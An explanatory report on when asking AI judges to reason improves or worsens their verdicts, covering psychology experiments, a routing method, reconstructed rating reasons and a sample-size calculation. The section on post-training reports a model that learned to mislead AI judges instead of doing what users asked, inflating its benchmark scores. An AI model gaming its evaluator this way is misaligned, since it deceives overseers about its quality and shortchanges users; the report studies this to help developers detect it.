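Reasoning is most likely to make an AI judge less accurate when the judge is predicting a matter of taste that it has already learned from many labelled examples, as in the test on Reddit stories. It is least likely to do so when one answer contains an error that the judge can find. For some judgments, such as which joke is funnier, nobody seems to have compared a judge with and without reasoning. Psychologists have similarly distinguished tasks that suit analysis from tasks that suit intuition, but the experiments support this distinction less clearly than the psychologists expected.

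### Does the type of task decide whether reasons help people?

In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) had people think about their reasons on one task that seemed to suit intuition and another that seemed to suit analysis. Giving reasons made judgments worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one. Ayal, Rusou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality* that McMackin and Slovic measured quality differently on the two tasks, which makes the results hard to compare.

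Ayal and colleagues therefore used the same measure for both tasks. Forty students saw pairs drawn from either eight photographs of men's faces or eight multiplications, and chose the nicer face or the larger product. The researchers told half the students on each task that logic leads to the best decisions, and had them write reasons for their view of both items before each choice. They told the other half to trust their gut feeling. They then counted circular preferences, as Leisti and Häkkinen did with photographs. Random choices would produce 14 on average.

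With faces, students who gave reasons averaged 2.5 circular preferences, compared with 0.4 for those who used gut feeling. With multiplications, students who gave reasons averaged fewer circular preferences (4.7, compared with 8.2) and picked the larger product more often (68% of the time, compared with 56%).

McMackin and Slovic found this pattern, but each average comes from only ten students. The difference for faces is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that reasons could not have helped. The study also had no group without instructions, so the advice to trust gut feeling may have made some students more consistent.

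An older study of highway engineers is more detailed and harder to interpret. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, asked 21 engineers to judge the beauty, safety and traffic capacity of 40 rural roads in Colorado. A journal paper, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition in expert judgment*, followed in 1987. Each engineer made all three judgments first from film of the roads, which encouraged intuition, then from bar graphs of the roads' features, and finally by writing a formula that calculated the answer from those features.

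The researchers expected engineers to judge beauty best with film and capacity best with formulas. The table shows how many engineers did best with a formula. The last column uses a measure that removes careless slips and inconsistency from the engineers' judgments.

| Judgment | What counted as correct | Best with a formula | Best with a formula, slips and inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|---|
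| Beauty | Ratings by 91 citizens | 18 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Safety | Accident rate over seven years | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Capacity | Calculation from an official manual | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Formulas did best on beauty, where the researchers expected them to do worst. If the three methods were equally good, a formula would come first for about seven of the 21 engineers. The final column is close to that for every judgment. The formulas' advantage on beauty therefore seems to have come from applying the same weights to every road rather than from finding better weights.

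The engineers also had help with the hardest part of writing formulas for beauty. They used ratings of eight visual features that 14 of the citizens had made after watching the film, so they only had to combine impressions that other people had already formed. Together, those ratings could explain about 94% of the variation in the roads' beauty scores. The engineers also wrote their formulas last, after two rounds of practice on the same roads.

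Hammond and colleagues did find some support for matching the way people think to the task. They scored how analytical each engineer's thinking was in each of the nine conditions, using measures such as the consistency of his judgments and his confidence in his method. Engineers tended to be less accurate the further their thinking was from the level of analysis that seemed to suit the task. The average correlation between this mismatch and accuracy was about −0.35.

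Analysis also produced the largest mistakes. One engineer meant to give minor features a weight of 0.08 in his safety formula but wrote 0.8, and his answers had almost no relation to the accident rates. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and his answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the correct ones, the worst of anyone's. Fixing that and a smaller mistake raised the correlation to 0.88, the best of anyone's. One wrong step can likewise reverse a reasoning judge's otherwise well-argued verdict. A majority vote over several chains of thought would usually correct this.

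Having to justify a judgment doesn't always change it. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, taught 144 people to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from features such as leg length. The features combined in a complicated way, so it helped to remember similar bugs. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them. This didn't push them towards simple rules or make them less accurate, although the researchers had expected it to do both. In a second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler rule, having to explain judgments didn't make people more accurate either.

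These participants explained each judgment after making it, and they learned the correct answer every time. Students in the jam and poster experiments thought about reasons first and received no feedback. This suggests that developers who want an explanation only for their records could, as a precaution, ask the judge for its verdict first. A language model writes in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't change it. But the request for an explanation is still in the prompt and could itself affect the verdict.

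### Which judgments are at risk for an AI judge?

The table applies the same question to AI judges. Evidence is direct if researchers compared versions of a judge with and without reasoning on that kind of judgment. It is indirect if it comes from comparing different models or from a related task.

| Judgment | Can anyone state the criteria? | Apparent effect of reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
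| Checking maths or code | Yes | Usually a large gain | Direct, several studies |
| Following instructions | Mostly | Gain for capable judges, possible loss for weak ones | Direct |
| Safety | Yes, but they depend on the developer's policy | Little change | Direct |
| Factual answers | Yes, but the judge must know the facts | Small gains and some losses | Direct |
| Style and tone | Partly | Little change, perhaps a slight loss | Direct but thin |
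| Humour | Hardly | Unknown | Absent |
| Fiction | Partly | Loss in one study, unclear in others | Direct for one way of training, otherwise indirect |
| Images | Yes for matching a description, hardly for beauty | Usually little change, sometimes a loss | Direct |
| One person's taste | Partly | Very small gain | Direct, one study |
| Near ties | Rarely, because good reasons conflict | More certain verdicts, but sometimes better predictions of how people split | Direct but mixed |

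Reasoning helps most when the judge has all the information it needs and has to work through it, as with a long proof. It has done little for judgments of safety or truth, even though a developer can write down what counts as a safe or true answer. A judge that lacks the relevant policy or fact needs a rubric or a reference source instead.

Humour could be as risky as fiction, since it is hard to explain why a joke works, but this is only a guess. Such guesses may be unreliable. The judge did very slightly better at judging personal taste when it wrote a profile of each person's preferences, even though taste seems like the sort of judgment that reasons would distort.

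Many requests involve several of these judgments. Suppose someone asks for a funny wedding speech of under 300 words that doesn't mention the groom's first wife. A judge can use reasoning to check each speech's length and whether it mentions the first wife, then choose the funnier speech without reasoning. Coyne's advice to split labelling into separate questions would suit this arrangement, because each part of the judge could then learn from the labels for its own question.

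Combining the parts is difficult. Guests may not mind if a very funny speech runs to 310 words, so a judge that rejects every speech with a fault would often disagree with them. The weight on each fault has to be fitted to people's choices, much as Cao and colleagues fitted the weights on their judges' ratings. None of the studies of stories or images tested a judge that reasoned about faults and answered directly about appeal.

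### Letting a program choose when to reason

A developer with a large, mixed collection of answers could instead train a small program, called a router, to decide for each pair whether the judge should reason. Zhang and colleagues proposed one, RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. When a judge reaches the same verdict with and without reasoning, reasoning only adds computation. When the verdicts differ, a router that picks the better mode can make the system more accurate than always reasoning or never reasoning.

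To train the router, the researchers run the judge in both modes on labelled pairs and record whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it used. The router reads the request and both answers, and gives a probability of using reasoning. Training looks for the router with the highest accuracy whose average cost stays within a budget. It does this by putting a price on tokens and maximising:

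accuracy − price × tokens used

The penalty on tokens rises if the router exceeds its budget and falls if it stays under. Suppose the penalty settles at 3 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens. If reasoning takes 3,000 extra tokens, its penalty is 9 points.

| Pair | Chance of a correct verdict, direct | Chance of a correct verdict, reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two solutions to a maths problem | 60% | 85% | Reason, because 25 is more than 9 |
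| Two explanations of why Mars is red | 98% | 98% | Answer directly |
| Two love poems | 66% | 62% | Answer directly, at any price |

A router trained this way may fail if users start sending different requests. If the share of maths problems doubles, for example, it may exceed its budget. RACER therefore trains the router for unfavourable mixtures of the training pairs. It gives more weight to pairs that the system judges wrongly when calculating accuracy, and to expensive pairs when calculating cost. The weight on a pair in the accuracy calculation is proportional to:

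e^((average reward − reward for this pair) / temperature)

The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the temperature controls how much extra weight wrong verdicts get. Suppose the system judges three pairs correctly and one wrongly. With a temperature of 1, the wrong pair's share of the weight rises from 25% to about 48%, and the weighted accuracy, which training tries to improve, is about 52% instead of 75%. A lower temperature would give even more weight to the mistake.

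Zhang and colleagues proved that their training problem has a single best solution and that their method approaches it at a steady rate. They also report that RACER was more accurate for its cost than the alternatives when the test data differed from the training data.

This protection covers only the kinds of request in RACER's training data, because RACER works by changing the weights on pairs in that data. It can prepare for more maths problems or fewer, but if the data contain no love poems, the router has no examples to show whether to treat them like maths problems. The router also learns whatever standard the labels use. The benchmarks in the study mostly record which answer is correct, so a developer who wants to know when reasoning makes judgments of taste worse would have to train the router on people's choices.

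### Teaching a judge reasons that fit people's ratings

A developer can also try to improve the reasoning. Most datasets record only the rating a person gave, because writing out the reasons takes much longer. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct those missing reasons, which they call thinking traces. They gave a reasoning model the same instructions and item, such as a short story, as the human raters, and had it reason to a rating several times. They kept only the reasoning that ended in the rating people had given.

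The researchers used these traces in two ways. They trained the models they could to write a trace and then a rating. For models they could only prompt, they rewrote the rating instructions. A language model summarised ten traces for each rating level into a step-by-step procedure. It also extracted short criticisms from another 50 traces per level. The researchers grouped similar criticisms and used the most typical ones to write a fuller description of each rating.

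Both methods significantly improved the judges' agreement with people on several datasets. The rewritten instructions also made different models agree more with one another.

A trace that ends in the right rating may still have little to do with why people gave it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model guessing at random five times would match a given rating at least once about 67% of the time. In one trace, the model gives a story 2 out of 5 for engagement, mainly because its scenes don't fit together and it ends abruptly. Readers may have found it dull for those reasons, or because they didn't care about the characters. Zhang, Gao and colleagues accept that their traces may be imperfect, and ask only whether the traces are useful.

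The filter can also remove the most informative examples. If people love a story that the model always rates poorly, none of the model's traces will match their judgment, so the story will contribute nothing to training. The judge may then learn to apply the model's existing preferences more consistently, while learning least about the cases where those preferences differ from people's. Developers can check for this by counting the items that never produce a match and testing the finished judge separately on similar items.

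### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

A judge that does well on a fixed set of test answers may do badly when another model trains on the judge's scores. The test answers are ones that models happened to write. During training, the model keeps changing its answers in whatever way raises those scores, so it tends to find answers that the judge overrates.

For example, suppose a judge gives top marks to an odd kind of answer that a model writes once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 738 answers has nearly an even chance of containing no such answers. Training with 117,000 requests and eight answers to each would produce more than 900 of them, even before the high scores led the model to write them more often.

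Liu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge in place of people. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, used those judges to train other models, and had the reference judge score the results. The table shows how well some of the smaller judges agreed with the reference judge on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows whether the reference judge ended up giving high scores to the models trained with each smaller judge.

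| Judge used for training | Agreement on fixed answers | High final scores from the reference judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | No |
| Direct, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Yes |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |

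Agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers was a poor guide to what happened in training. The direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but models learned to exploit it. They eventually earned almost perfect scores from that judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger direct judges only delayed this. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less with the reference judge, yet models trained with it kept earning higher scores from the reference judge.

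Those gains did not mean better answers. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the most successful models and found that it had learned to mislead AI judges instead of doing what users asked. It used the same approach in all of them. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against this approach didn't solve the problem.

The approach also worked on a judge outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses AI judges, this small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A developer who looked only at the leaderboard would have concluded that training had produced an excellent writer.

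The reasoning judges may have done well partly because they shared the reference judge's weaknesses. The successful ones had learned to imitate its reasoning, and judges not trained on that reasoning were exploited in the same way as the direct judges. If a judge makes the same mistakes as the reference judge, a model that exploits those mistakes will raise its scores from both.

Longer reasoning helped too, at least by the reference judge's scores. Judges that learned to write about 980 tokens trained stronger models than judges that wrote about 200 or 43. But since no people rated the models' answers, the experiment can't show whether reasoning judges are better than direct ones at training models that people like. It does show that developers should have people compare samples of the model's answers throughout training, because another AI judge may not detect problems.

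### A test that a developer could run

A fairly simple experiment could fill a gap left by the studies of stories and images. A developer would run one model on the same pairs with reasoning on and off, then compare both sets of verdicts with several people's choices.

Most of the precautions follow from problems in earlier studies. The developer should use the same prompt in both conditions, except that the direct judge must have no room to write out its reasoning. The developer should also present the answers in both orders in each mode, count missing verdicts separately, and run each mode twice. If 8% of verdicts change between identical runs, a 10% change between modes is weak evidence that reasoning had an effect.

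The pairs should cover different kinds of judgment, with separate results for each. For questions of taste, both answers in a pair should follow the request and have no obvious errors. The developer should decide in advance whose preferences count.

The number of pairs depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose reasoning changes accuracy by 3 percentage points. Both modes judge the same pairs, so only the pairs where their verdicts differ can affect the comparison. When the verdicts match, both are right or both are wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs approximately:

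pairs needed = 7.85 × (share of verdicts that differ) / (difference in accuracy)²

If reasoning changes 20% of verdicts, this gives:

7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 1,740 pairs

If reasoning changed 10% of verdicts, 870 pairs would be enough, and if it changed 30%, the test would need about 2,610. Testing each mode on a separate set of pairs would take many more, about 3,550 per mode if the accuracies were 70% and 73%.

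These figures assume perfect labels. If each label matches the answer most people prefer only 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's, a true difference of 3 points will appear as 1.8. The test then needs about 4,850 pairs with one label each. With five labels per pair, the majority would be right about 94% of the time, the difference would appear as 2.65 points, and about 2,230 pairs would be enough.

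Five labels for each of 2,230 pairs is 11,150 labels, more than twice as many as the single-label version needs. Labeling more pairs once each is cheaper if the only aim is to detect an average difference. The extra labels are worth their cost because they show which pairs are near ties. The developer can then check whether reasoning does more harm on 3–2 splits than on unanimous choices, and whether the judge's confidence matches how divided people were.

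The developer can cut the cost by first running the judge in both modes on every pair, which is cheap, and then asking people to label only the pairs where the two modes disagree. If the modes disagree on 20% of pairs, the five-label version needs about 2,230 labels instead of 11,150. This lowers the cost from about $14,500 to $2,900, at the roughly $1.30 per labelled pair that Banerjee and colleagues report. Labelling a small random sample of the other pairs would show how accurate the judge is overall.

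All these numbers are probably too low for questions of taste, because a judge's verdict is most likely to change on close calls, where people's labels are least reliable. If individual labels on those pairs were right only 65% of the time, the five-label version would need about 6,200 pairs, and people would label about 1,240 of them.

The calculation also applies to each kind of judgment separately, so 1,740 pairs spread over ten kinds would be too few to find a 3-point difference in any of them. Even if reasoning had no effect on any kind, testing all ten would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer with a limited budget would learn more by choosing one kind in advance, such as short stories with no obvious faults, and testing it with enough pairs.
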